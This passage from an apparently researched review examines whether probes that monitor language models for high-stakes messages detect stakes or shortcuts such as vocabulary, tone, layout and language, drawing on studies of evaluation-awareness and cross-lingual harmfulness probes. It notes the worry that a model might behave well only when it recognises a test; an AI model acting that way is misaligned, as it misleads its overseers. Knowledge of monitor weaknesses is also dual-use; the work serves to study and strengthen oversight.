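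The only test of a high-stakes probe in a fifth language is a student project by Wiryadi from early 2026. Wiryadi translated the existing evaluation datasets into Indonesian, which was absent from the training data, and applied the probes without retraining them. The average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 with Llama 3.1 8B (averaged over ten seeds) and from 0.897 to 0.887 with Gemma 3 12B.

This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the original. Its scores are well below the ceiling, so a moderate loss would be visible. And because the Indonesian messages are translations, they have the same content as the source messages, whereas in the original experiment GPT-4o wrote the Hindi and English messages separately. But translated text may be more uniform than what Indonesian speakers actually write, and Indonesian is far from the least documented language. Wiryadi reports a loss of 6–13% from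 moving between synthetic and natural text, compared with about 1% from changing the language, and concludes that the former is the more pressing concern.

McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for messages ranging from about 20 to about 200 words, and it only had to match these lengths roughly. The synthetic test messages average 99 tokens, with a standard deviation of 98. At about 1.4 tokens per word, estimated from the requested lengths, a typical long message has just under 300 tokens. Two of the existing datasets they used for evaluation average around 800 tokens. The transfer experiment therefore shows that a probe trained on one or two sentences can cope with a long paragraph, and vice versa, but it doesn't test texts as long as an ordinary medical report.

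The messages in the four tones may differ less than their labels suggest. In the appendix, McKenzie and colleagues print the messages that GPT-4o wrote for the coastal town and the compost bin when it had to make the user sound vulnerable. The teacher with the failing compost project asks, "how can I, as an anxious teacher, reignite student enthusiasm", and mentions "sustainable practices". The message states the emotion, but the rest sounds like formal, professional writing.

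If many of the vulnerable messages read like this, moving from a polite tone to a vulnerable one changes only a few words, so a small transfer gap is unsurprising. The angry messages about the construction site and the dinner plans are more convincing. But a frightened person may write in fragments, misspell words or leave out the fact that makes the situation dangerous, and the experiment doesn't test such messages. It also doesn't test jokes, sarcasm or a flat, clinical tone.

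The prompt styles differ in grammar and in who appears to be speaking. This variation matters because a probe might otherwise learn to associate a question mark or the word "I" with high stakes. However, every example is a single, self-contained message. Real chatbot traffic includes long conversations, in which a user might mention chest pain in the second message and ask about running shoes in the tenth. No probe in this experiment was trained or tested on such conversations.

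## Why equal accuracy across variations does not show what the probe detects

In the transfer experiment, the probe's accuracy fell only slightly when the language, length, tone or style of the messages changed. A probe that had learned nothing about stakes could have produced the same result by relying on some other feature that occurs with the high-stakes label equally often in every variation.

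### A matrix full of 90s

A classifier that flags messages only because they sound urgent could be equally accurate in every language. In an invented test set in English, French, German and Hindi, 90% of the high-stakes messages in each language sound urgent and 90% of the low-stakes messages do not. The classifier gets 45 of 50 high-stakes and 45 of 50 low-stakes messages right in Hindi, and is equally accurate in the other three languages. The training language makes no difference because the classifier learns the same rule from all four. All 16 cells of the transfer matrix therefore show 90%, and every transfer gap is zero. A probe that detected stakes but misclassified one message in ten would produce the same matrix.

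Real users may write calmly about serious problems and frantically about trivial ones. If urgency matches the label in only 60% of their messages, the urgency classifier's accuracy falls to 60%. The probe that detects stakes stays at 90%, as long as its errors are unrelated to urgency.

The zero gap doesn't even require the shortcut to work equally well everywhere. Let m_j be the share of messages in variation j for which the shortcut matches the label. A classifier that uses only the shortcut has accuracy A_ij = m_j whichever variation i it trained on, provided that m_i is above one half, so that training teaches it the right direction. The transfer gap is then

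G_ij = A_jj − A_ij = m_j − m_j = 0.

If urgency matched the label in only 60% of the Hindi messages, every cell in the Hindi column would be 60%, and the gaps would still be zero. An experimenter would notice the low column, but might conclude that the language model is worse at Hindi.

High-stakes probes have an AUROC of over 0.99 on the synthetic messages, which corresponds to an accuracy of around 95% or more. A single shortcut that matches the label in 90% of messages can't reach that accuracy, but several together can. For example, an urgent tone, a mention of the authorities and the absence of words like "minor" might each match the label in 90% of messages. If their errors are independent, a majority vote among the three is right in 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of cases. On data where each matches the label only 60% of the time, the same vote is right in 64.8% of cases.

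### How far word counts go

The synthetic messages contain shortcuts of roughly this strength. The bag-of-words classifier that McKenzie and colleagues built for their filter reaches 88.9% accuracy on the training data just by counting words such as "crisis" and "minor".

The paper doesn't state whether this figure was measured before or after the filtering. The wording suggests after, because the sentence follows the description of the removed messages and refers to "our training data". But it could also describe the classifier used to pick out the words, in which case the figure for the final dataset would be lower. It is also unclear whether the researchers tested the classifier on messages it hadn't trained on. If they didn't, its accuracy on new messages might be lower, because a classifier with a separate weight for each of several thousand words can partly memorise 8,000 messages.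 The dataset is public, so anyone could refit the classifier to check.

Even at face value, the word classifier's 88.9% accuracy doesn't mean that the probe merely counts words. If the word classifier gets 88.9% of a set of messages right and the probe gets 95% right, the probe must correctly classify at least about 55% of the messages that the word classifier gets wrong (6.1 of 11.1 percentage points).

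It is harder to tell what else the probe uses. The word classifier has to learn "disaster" and "catastrophe" separately, from examples of each. A language model's activations for the two words are probably similar, so a probe can learn one rule for alarming vocabulary and apply it to words that never occurred in its training data. Such a probe would beat the word classifier even if it did not detect how serious the consequences were.

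The finished probe responds to wording to some extent. McKenzie and colleagues report that deliberately mild phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes made it less reliable in serious situations, and that the word "emergency" alone could trigger a false alarm. They list the confounders in their synthetic data among the study's limitations. The reported examples are too few to show how often wording determines the probe's output.

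*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2024) introduces a way to get a better estimate without new data. It looks for such biases in an existing test set, even one with the same bias as the training data, by comparing a model's performance on examples with common and uncommon pairings of feature and label. For a high-stakes probe, a high-stakes message containing "crisis" would be a common pairing and a low-stakes message containing it an uncommon one. A permutation test shuffles the messages between the two groups many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

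The same comparison can be made for all the words at once. If a probe with 97% accuracy overall were right on 80% of the messages that the word classifier gets wrong, it would be right on about 99% of the rest. A difference that large would suggest that the probe relies a good deal on vocabulary.

### Two replies on behalf of the probe

McKenzie and colleagues also trained a more careful word classifier to see whether probes add anything to simple word statistics. It uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a message and the fewer messages it appears in overall. A support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two classes, then separates high-stakes from low-stakes messages. The researchers also tried plain word counts and logistic regression, but TF-IDF with a support vector machine worked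 best. When trained on the synthetic messages and tested on existing datasets, this classifier did far worse than the attention probe.

The word classifier failed on text by other authors, but the probe did not. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut argument, which is that the probe learned only the words GPT-4o favours.

But the comparison favours the probe, because a TF-IDF classifier ignores words that weren't in its training data. If no synthetic message contains "haemorrhage", the word doesn't affect how the classifier rates a medical report. The probe starts from activations that already reflect what "haemorrhage" means, so it could use the word even if it responded only to alarming vocabulary. The result therefore shows that the probe doesn't rely on a fixed list of words, though it could still be relying on a general sense of which words sound serious.

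*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, notes that some researchers compare a probe with a classifier trained on static word embeddings, which are vectors that represent each word's meaning regardless of context. This baseline would help here because a classifier that averaged these vectors would capture the similarity between "haemorrhage" and "bleeding", but not whether someone is having a haemorrhage or writing an essay about them. If it came close to the attention probe on the existing datasets, vocabulary would explain most of the probe's success. If it did much worse, the probe would have to be using context.

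The second reply is that the transfer from English to Hindi rules out every shortcut that depends on English spelling. Hindi messages use a different script and hardly any of the same words, so a probe that relied on English words would not work on them. French and German are weaker tests of this, since "minimal", one of the words that best predict a low-stakes label, is spelled the same in English, French and German.

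A probe that relies on a shortcut, such as particular words, can still work in another language. If the language model represents "emergency" and its Hindi translation in similar ways, a probe that responds to one will respond to the other. Shortcuts are more likely to carry over here because GPT-4o wrote the Hindi messages from the same kind of situation descriptions as the English ones. If GPT-4o tends to call low-stakes problems small or simple in English, it probably does so in Hindi too.

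A change in length, tone or style need not change the vocabulary much. An angry message about a chemical leak and a polite one can both contain "toxic", "safety" and "authorities". A word classifier trained on polite messages might do just as well on angry ones. Running it through the same transfer matrix would show whether it does, but McKenzie and colleagues don't report this baseline. If the word classifier had no transfer gap either, the probe's lack of one would be little evidence that the probe had learned the concept.

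### Balanced pairs and the reversed test

Because of the pairing, tone predicts almost nothing about the label in the training data. When a probe trains only on casual messages, tone doesn't vary, so it can't predict the label at all. Testing that probe on angry messages shows whether an unfamiliar tone affects its scores, but not what the probe would learn if tone and stakes were correlated in training.

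To find that out, an experimenter has to create a misleading correlation in the training set and then reverse it in a test set. The training set would contain equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes messages. Of the high-stakes messages, 90% would be angry and the rest casual, while 90% of the low-stakes messages would be casual and the rest angry. One test set would have the same proportions. In the other, 90% of the high-stakes messages would be casual and 90% of the low-stakes ones angry.

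The table shows how three hypothetical probes would perform. The mixed probe uses both tone and stakes, and is 99% accurate when they point the same way and 75% accurate when they conflict.

| What the probe uses | Accuracy with the training proportions | Accuracy with the proportions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Only tone | 90% | 10% |
| Only stakes | 97% | 97% |
| Both | 96.6% | 77.4% |

An ordinary test would hardly distinguish the mixed probe from the one that uses only stakes, since their scores differ by 0.4 points, compared with almost 20 in the reversed test. The published dataset has 1,821 angry and 2,295 casual messages, which is enough for this experiment if roughly half of each are high-stakes.

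*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a more extreme version for other concepts. In one example, all the training passages are either Spanish code or English prose, so a classifier can separate them by language or by whether they contain code. Testing it on English code and Spanish prose shows which of the two it learned. The study ran 1,326 such tests among 37 features, using a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The work was done at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, partly with an automated research system.

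Language was among the strongest features, so it usually prevailed over other features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it moved the average activation of a passage. Language affects every word, while a harmful suggestion may take up only one sentence. However, making every sentence an egregious lie barely strengthened lying as a feature.

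Stakes was not one of the 37 features, but if it behaves like harmfulness, a probe trained on data where all the high-stakes messages were in Hindi and all the low-stakes ones in English would probably learn to recognise Hindi. GPT-4o's paired messages would then be an important safeguard, because they keep the probe from learning any of the four controlled properties in place of stakes. Any uncontrolled property that changes the activations would also be much more worrying.

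These results call for some caution because the correlations in training were perfect, so nothing penalised a probe for choosing the wrong feature. If the correlation had been 90%, the exceptions would have pushed the probe towards stakes. Language was also a much weaker feature in the middle layers of the model, and the high-stakes probes read layer 31 of 80. The write-up gives about an 80% chance that its overall story is correct and more than a 50% chance that at least one of its conclusions is wrong.

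The reversed test also answers a slightly different question from the one a company would ask about a finished probe. It shows which cue the training method prefers when both are available. The published probe trained on messages with balanced tones, so it had little reason to learn tone in the first place. For that probe, the suspects are the shortcuts that pairing left in place, and the way to test it is to write messages in which the suspected shortcut and the stakes conflict. Two invented examples, built from telling words that McKenzie and colleagues list, are:

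- "Crisis! We're out of oat milk and my trust in this office is gone."
- "Probably something minor, but my baby's lips look a bit blue after her nap."

A few hundred such messages in each language would show whether the probe responds to the vocabulary or the situation. But they would test only the shortcuts someone had thought of, so a probe could pass and still depend on some pattern in GPT-4o's text that nobody has noticed.

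### What control tasks can and cannot add

Researchers ran into a related problem years earlier, when they trained probes to predict grammatical properties from language models' activations and took high accuracy as evidence that the models had learned grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) pointed out that a powerful enough probe could learn the task by itself.

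Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

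On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network's accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn random labels nearly as well as real ones.

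*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the method because the control task looks nothing like natural language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

Control tasks are also hard to apply to a property of a whole message, as Belinkov notes about sentences. If each message got a random label, a probe could memorise the training messages, but it would score about 50% on new ones because no pattern links messages to labels. A high-stakes probe with 95% accuracy would then have a selectivity of 45 points. So would a probe that detected only urgency, if urgency matched the label 95% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations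 encode the target property. That inference is too strong for a high-stakes probe. High selectivity can rule out memorisation, but a probe can also achieve it by learning urgency, which is a real pattern in the text.

A control is more useful when it targets a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks every other link. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other, so position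 alone can't explain their performance.

The same design would work for stakes. An experimenter could sort the messages into ten bands by their word-classifier score, so that the messages in each band had similarly alarming vocabulary. Shuffling the labels within each band would keep the link between vocabulary and stakes but remove any other link between the messages and their labels. If a probe trained on the real labels did no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it would have learned only what the word scores capture.

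*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied a control of this kind to published studies that try to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. The studies share a test set in which the examples of testing are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the examples of ordinary use are real user requests. These two kinds of text look so different that a direction in the activations carrying no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score. McKenzie and colleagues' paired messages are much better matched, because GPT-4o wrote both halves of each pair to the same instructions, but nobody has measured how much of the high-stakes probe's score a similar control would reproduce.

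### One model as author and judge

GPT-4o both wrote the messages and rated them. When it wrote a message that was meant to be low-stakes, it could signal this with a word like "minor", and it could use the same signal when it rated the message. The filter then kept only messages with clear ratings, which favours messages with plain signals. A shortcut that GPT-4o uses in both writing and rating would therefore match the label in every language, length, tone and style, so a probe that detected only the shortcut could also produce the matrix full of 90s.

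McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular interpretation of stakes, but point out that people mostly share that interpretation. The study's main contributors rated a sample from each of the existing datasets, with two people rating each text. They agreed with GPT-4o's label in 86.7% of cases and with each other in 77.6%.

People agreed more with GPT-4o than with one another, which is what we'd expect if GPT-4o's labels were close to the consensus. If two people each disagree with GPT-4o in 13.3% of cases, independently of each other, they will agree with each other in 0.867² + 0.133² = 77% of cases. If they had shared an idea of stakes that differed from GPT-4o's, they would have agreed with each other more often. But the sample was small, and the published margin of error for agreement between people is about 14 points either way, so a moderate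 shared difference could have gone unnoticed. The raters had also designed the study, and people who had never discussed the concept might see it differently.

This check supports the labels, but it doesn't rule out that the probe detects GPT-4o's writing style. GPT-4o could rate every message exactly as a person would and still write its high-stakes messages in a recognisable way. Separating stakes from style requires messages that GPT-4o didn't write, and the synthetic transfer experiment has none.

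If the same situations appear in both the training and test splits, the probe could also be relying on their details. Keeping all messages about a situation in the same split would prevent this, but the probe could still rely on GPT-4o's general habits of phrasing.

The tests in the table would address these limits one at a time. Most need only the published dataset and a few hours of computing.

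| Limit of the transfer experiment | Test that would remove it | Result that would favour a probe that detects stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing keeps tone from predicting stakes, so the probe never has to choose between them | Train with 90% of high-stakes messages angry and 90% of low-stakes ones casual, then reverse the proportions; repeat for language, length and style | Accuracy stays almost the same after the reversal |
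| Individual words predict most of the labels | Test the probe on the messages that the word classifier gets wrong, and run the word classifier through the same transfer matrix | The probe does nearly as well on those messages as on the rest |
| A general sense of alarming vocabulary could work in every language | Compare the probe with static word embeddings and with labels shuffled within bands of similar word scores | The probe clearly beats both |
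| Suspected shortcuts agree with the label in most test messages | Write trivial messages with alarming words and serious ones with mild words, in all four languages | The probe follows the situation in each language |
| GPT-4o wrote and rated every message | Use messages written by people, with labels from several raters who took no part in the study | Accuracy stays high on clear cases |
| Messages about one situation may appear in both splits | Assign whole situations to either training or testing, then repeat the transfer experiment | Accuracy barely changes, with or without a change of language |

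## Experiments on other probes that vary language and prompt format

Researchers have run similar tests on probes for other concepts. They have swapped the formats of two classes, reworded the prompts that define a concept, and tested English-trained probes on languages such as Telugu and Amharic. None of these probes detects stakes, so we can't infer a high-stakes probe's accuracy from their scores. But the experiments show which kinds of training data help a probe stay accurate when the format or language changes.

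### A test detector that learned the layout

Several groups have trained probes to detect whether a language model is processing a test or a real user's request. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, its test results would be misleading. The usual training set contrasts benchmark questions with chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. For example, many benchmark questions end with four lettered options, but few chat messages do.

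Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout from purpose with four sets of prompts, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| | Purpose: test | Purpose: ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from three standard benchmarks | Chat messages that another language model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test | Chat messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations |

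The benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages 113, so a probe could have used length to tell them apart. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew an equal number of chat messages from each band. This left 1,076 prompts in each set, with similar lengths.

Devbunova then trained one probe the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, and another on all four sets. In the second probe's training data, both classes contained both layouts. For layer 24, the table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

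| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | Chat messages | Rewritten chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe is about 99% accurate on benchmark questions and chat messages. On the two sets where layout and purpose conflict, it is about 3% accurate, which is about what we'd expect from a probe that uses only layout. The result is almost the same at every layer Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31. The probe trained on all four sets is about 96% accurate on the conflicting sets.

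The 94.5% is the most convincing of these figures. The dialogue lines are a poor stand-in for a free-form test, because the opening line of a conversation may not look like a test when read alone. The success of training on all four sets is also weak evidence of generalisation, because Devbunova tested that probe only on new prompts from the same four sources and not on a fifth format. The probe could have learned to recognise MuTual's dialogues and the rewriting model's style.

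In a side test more relevant to high-stakes probes, Devbunova had the chat messages rewritten in a formal, academic tone but kept them free-form. The usual probe still classified almost none of them as tests. If Devbunova had varied only tone, the probe would have seemed robust, but tone didn't affect it because it relied on layout. Similarly, the high-stakes probe's consistent performance across tones doesn't show what it relies on instead.

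Rewriting can also hide a probe's reliance on a shortcut. At first, the rewriting model added answers to some of the chat messages, and the usual probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed these answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. Anyone who uses a language model to rewrite high-stakes messages in a new format would also need to check for added answers.

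### One concept in 36 wordings

Noël studied the same concept but kept the tasks fixed and changed only the passage that introduces them. Six passages present a task as a test, and six present it as ordinary use. For example, one test passage warns that an oversight team is watching the session, and one ordinary passage describes a job an agent is halfway through for a user. For each of the 36 pairs of test and ordinary passages, the direction is the average activation with the test passage minus the average with the ordinary passage, over identical tasks.

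Noël compared the directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Across ten models from four families, directions built from the same two passages but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different combinations of passages had an average cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Even the average cosine of 0.375 is too high an estimate of the agreement between unrelated wordings, because it includes pairs of combinations that share a passage. Each combination shares one passage with 10 of the other 35. In Noël's breakdown, 27.3% of the variance in the directions is common to all the wordings, 39.9% depends on the test passage and 31.5% on the ordinary passage. Two directions that share neither passage therefore have an expected cosine of about 0.27.

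We can roughly convert a cosine into an accuracy by assuming that activations vary equally in every direction. A probe whose direction has a cosine of c with the right one then keeps a fraction c of the separation between the classes, so a cosine of 0.27 would reduce 95% accuracy to about 67%. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual loss could be far smaller or larger.

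On the same assumption, a rotation of 35 degrees causes a drop of only about four points, from 95% to 91%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a consistent result. A probe for harmful requests, trained on a base model, kept a similar AUROC on two models derived from it, although the direction for harmfulness had rotated by up to 35 degrees. We should therefore worry about rotations of 68 or 74 degrees, but not necessarily about moderate ones.

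The wording also changed which language model scored best. Noël contrasted the same test passage with each of two ordinary passages and scored the resulting directions by how far the best layer's AUROC was from chance. When the ordinary passage described an agent at work, the score was 0.19 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 0.22 for one with 7 billion. When it described a production system answering an app's users, the score was 0.25 for the smaller model and 0.13 for the larger. Comparisons of high-stakes probes across language models could likewise depend on the training prompts.

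Adding passages helps more than adding tasks. The variance shares imply that if each direction averaged over six test passages and six ordinary ones, two directions from entirely separate passages would have a cosine of about 0.70 instead of 0.27. Adding tasks while keeping the same passages would change almost nothing, because a single task was enough to recover a combination's direction with a cosine of 0.99.

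The high-stakes data already have much of this variety, because GPT-4o wrote every message in different words. Noël made the same measurement on a set of prompts released by Manek, which also vary in wording. One item gave a cosine of only 0.138, but directions from separate halves of the set had a cosine of 0.931. The high-stakes messages should behave similarly. We can learn little about stakes from one pair about dead fish and compost, but the effects of such topics should largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. Any phrasing that GPT-4o repeats across all the pairs won't cancel out.

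### From English to lower-resource languages

The usual explanation for transfer between languages is that a model's middle layers represent meaning in a form partly shared across languages. On this account, the early layers convert words from any language into this form, and the last layers convert the result into words in the language of the reply. A probe trained on the middle layers with English messages could then also work on Hindi ones.

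A simple formula shows how a partly shared form could fail. Suppose the activation for a message x in language L is

a = s_L·m(x) + b_L + noise,

where m(x) is the meaning, s_L is the strength with which the model represents meaning in that language, and b_L is an offset common to all messages in the language. The probe's score is then

θ·a = s_L(θ·m(x)) + θ·b_L + noise.

The offset shifts every score equally, while a smaller s_L brings the two classes closer together. In the table's invented examples, scores above 0 count as high-stakes and the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 1.2.

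| | Average high-stakes score | Average low-stakes score | AUROC | Accuracy | High-stakes messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.99 | 95% | 5% |
| A language with an offset of −1.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 0.99 | 83% | 34% |
| A language with half the strength | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.88 | 80% | 20% |

Moving the threshold to −1.5 would fully correct for the offset, but no change of threshold can make up for a weaker signal. The high-stakes transfer experiment measured accuracy, so either problem would have shown up in French, German or Hindi if it were this large.

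Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found clear signs of an offset. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. They computed the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests in ten languages with plenty of online text, including English, French, German and Chinese. This direction still separated the two classes in the six lowest-resource languages, which included Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. The AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages.

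The models' behaviour generalised much less well across languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. A probe can therefore detect a property even in languages where the model often fails to act on it.

The harmful requests scored lower on average in the low-resource languages, so thresholds set on high-resource data often worked poorly. Just one or two labelled examples of each class in the new language often improved classification. A company with users who write in Swahili could do the same for a high-stakes probe at almost no cost.

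Aziz and colleagues also produced a transfer matrix by adding examples from one low-resource language to the high-resource training data, then testing the classifier on that language and the other five. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct.

| Language model | Average F1 when the added language matches the test language | Average F1 when it doesn't | Gap |
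|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 | 0.176 |

The languages and training method are the same in every row, so the gap depends heavily on the language model. This is a reason for caution about the high-stakes result, because a small transfer gap on one language model, even one with 70 billion parameters, doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

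### Harmless requests that look harmful

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) argue that Aziz and colleagues' test was too easy. If the harmless requests look nothing like the harmful ones, a probe can separate them without detecting harm. Balani and Panda trained probes on two kinds of English data and tested them in nine other languages. The easy data contrast harmful instructions with ordinary ones from an unrelated dataset. The hard data come from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

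The table shows AUROCs for English and five of the other languages.

| Test language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
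| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The English probe seems to work in almost every language on the easy data, but it performs close to chance in Amharic on the hard data. Some estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for Telugu on Qwen is 0.67 to 0.90), but both models show the same pattern.

Bad translation could produce that pattern, since Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small model (600 million parameters). To check, they translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese got almost the same similarity score, but moving from easy to hard data lowered the AUROC on Qwen by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

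This check can miss the errors that matter here, because XSTest relies on double meanings. The target language may have no word for "kill" that applies to both people and computer processes. A translator that always chooses the violent word turns a harmless question into a strange or harmful one. Translating it back could still give "kill", so the prompt would look unchanged.

The choice of layer may also explain some of the loss. Balani and Panda used the layer that worked best in English, which on Qwen was layer 13 of 28 for the easy data and layer 23 for the hard data. Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 of the same model. If late layers are more specific to each language, using layer 23 could have added to the loss. But on Aya the best English layer for the hard data was 20 of 32, closer to the middle, and the losses were similar. Testing the hard data at layer 15 of Qwen would help show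 whether the choice of layer matters.

Balani and Panda also contradict themselves when they describe the 200 "harmful" prompts as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. This is probably a slip, because their counts match those of XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If the description were accurate, the probe would have learned to separate two groups of harmless prompts, and the results would mean very little.

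Balani and Panda also considered how many tokens the model's tokenizer splits each word into. On Qwen, the Telugu prompts needed about 8.2 tokens per English word, which might weaken the signal at the last token, the only one their probe reads. But Hindi needed 5.3, slightly more than Amharic, and the probe's performance fell far less on Hindi. With only nine languages, the study can't separate the effect of scarce training text from that of long token sequences. A high-stakes attention probe reads every token, so long sequences may affect it less.

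These results are fairly reassuring for the four languages in the high-stakes experiment. AUROC fell by less than one point in French on both models, and in Hindi by about seven points on Qwen and two on Aya. The high-stakes messages probably lie between the easy and hard data in difficulty, since they come in matched pairs but revealing words still separate most of them. Good transfer to Hindi on such messages doesn't rule out a loss on messages with misleading wording.

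Balani and Panda's prompts in the other nine languages are all translations. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) proposes comparing literal translations with versions adapted to the local culture. The same comparison would be useful for high-stakes probes, because GPT-4o wrote the Hindi messages in the stakes data from English descriptions.

### Features that exist only in English

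Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes still work when language or wording changes. Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, is the source of the high-stakes attention probe. The researchers trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B and tested each on 300 altered examples. For three tasks, they changed the language of the text. For three more, which ask about historical figures' sex, nationality or profession, they altered the names or replaced them with cartoon characters. For the last two, they used existing, more extreme versions of tests for grammar and logical entailment.

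They compared ordinary logistic regression on the activations with probes that use a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list, and many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Overall, the ordinary probes generalised better to the altered data.

The most informative example is the task of detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single autoencoder feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature responded to the English phrase but not to the French one. The researchers also removed features that seemed irrelevant to the task, in case the probe had learned a shortcut. This raised the AUROC by only 0.024, so the feature's dependence on English was the main problem.

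The feature detected what it was supposed to detect, but only in English, which is a different fault from relying on a shortcut. A high-stakes probe trained on English could similarly put weight on a feature that responds to "chest pain" but not to its Hindi translation. Its performance would probably drop less than the single feature's did, because the probe can also use other parts of the activation that the two languages share. Recognising a fixed phrase is also a much simpler task than judging stakes.

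Kantamneni and colleagues also found a format shortcut. In a dataset of texts by people and ChatGPT, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and one feature that responded mainly to punctuation identified them with an AUROC of 0.82. Like Devbunova's, their main probes read only the last token, so the way a text ends can strongly affect their output. An attention probe can learn to give the last token little weight, but it may not.

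### Reporting the gap itself

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, show how to summarise a transfer matrix in a few numbers. They trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on 40 datasets, each targeting a particular construction, and tested every probe on all 40. For probes applied at the end of the sentence, accuracy averaged 6.6 points higher when the training and test sentences involved the same grammatical phenomenon than when they involved different ones. This advantage ranged from 2.1 to 11.0 points across 25 language models.

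They also trained each probe 100 times on different samples and compared it with probes trained on shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful only if it beat the shuffled version significantly and by at least five points. The high-stakes appendix would be much more informative if it gave an average gap, a range and a comparison of this kind.

Li and Kim then tested English-trained probes on French, German, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. In the Llama models, almost as many probes succeeded as when the training and test languages matched, possibly because Meta explicitly trained these models on text in several languages. Far fewer probes succeeded in Qwen3-4B and one of the OLMo models. The amount of transfer depended on the language model, as in Aziz and colleagues' matrix, but this time Llama did well.

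### Why some probes survive a change of format

Devbunova's two probes were trained to detect the same concept from the same layer of the same language model. Only their training data differed, but accuracy on the conflicting sets was 3% for one and 96% for the other.

A little algebra shows why. Let c be the change in the activation when the purpose changes from ordinary use to a test, and f the change when the layout changes from free-form to benchmark. Suppose that c and f are at right angles, and measure everything relative to a free-form chat message. A probe that uses the difference between class averages then gives these scores:

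| Prompts | Activation | Score if θ = c + f | Score if θ = c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | c + f | \|c\|² + \|f\|² | \|c\|² |
| Dialogue lines | c | \|c\|² | \|c\|² |
| Chat messages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewritten chat messages | f | \|f\|² | 0 |

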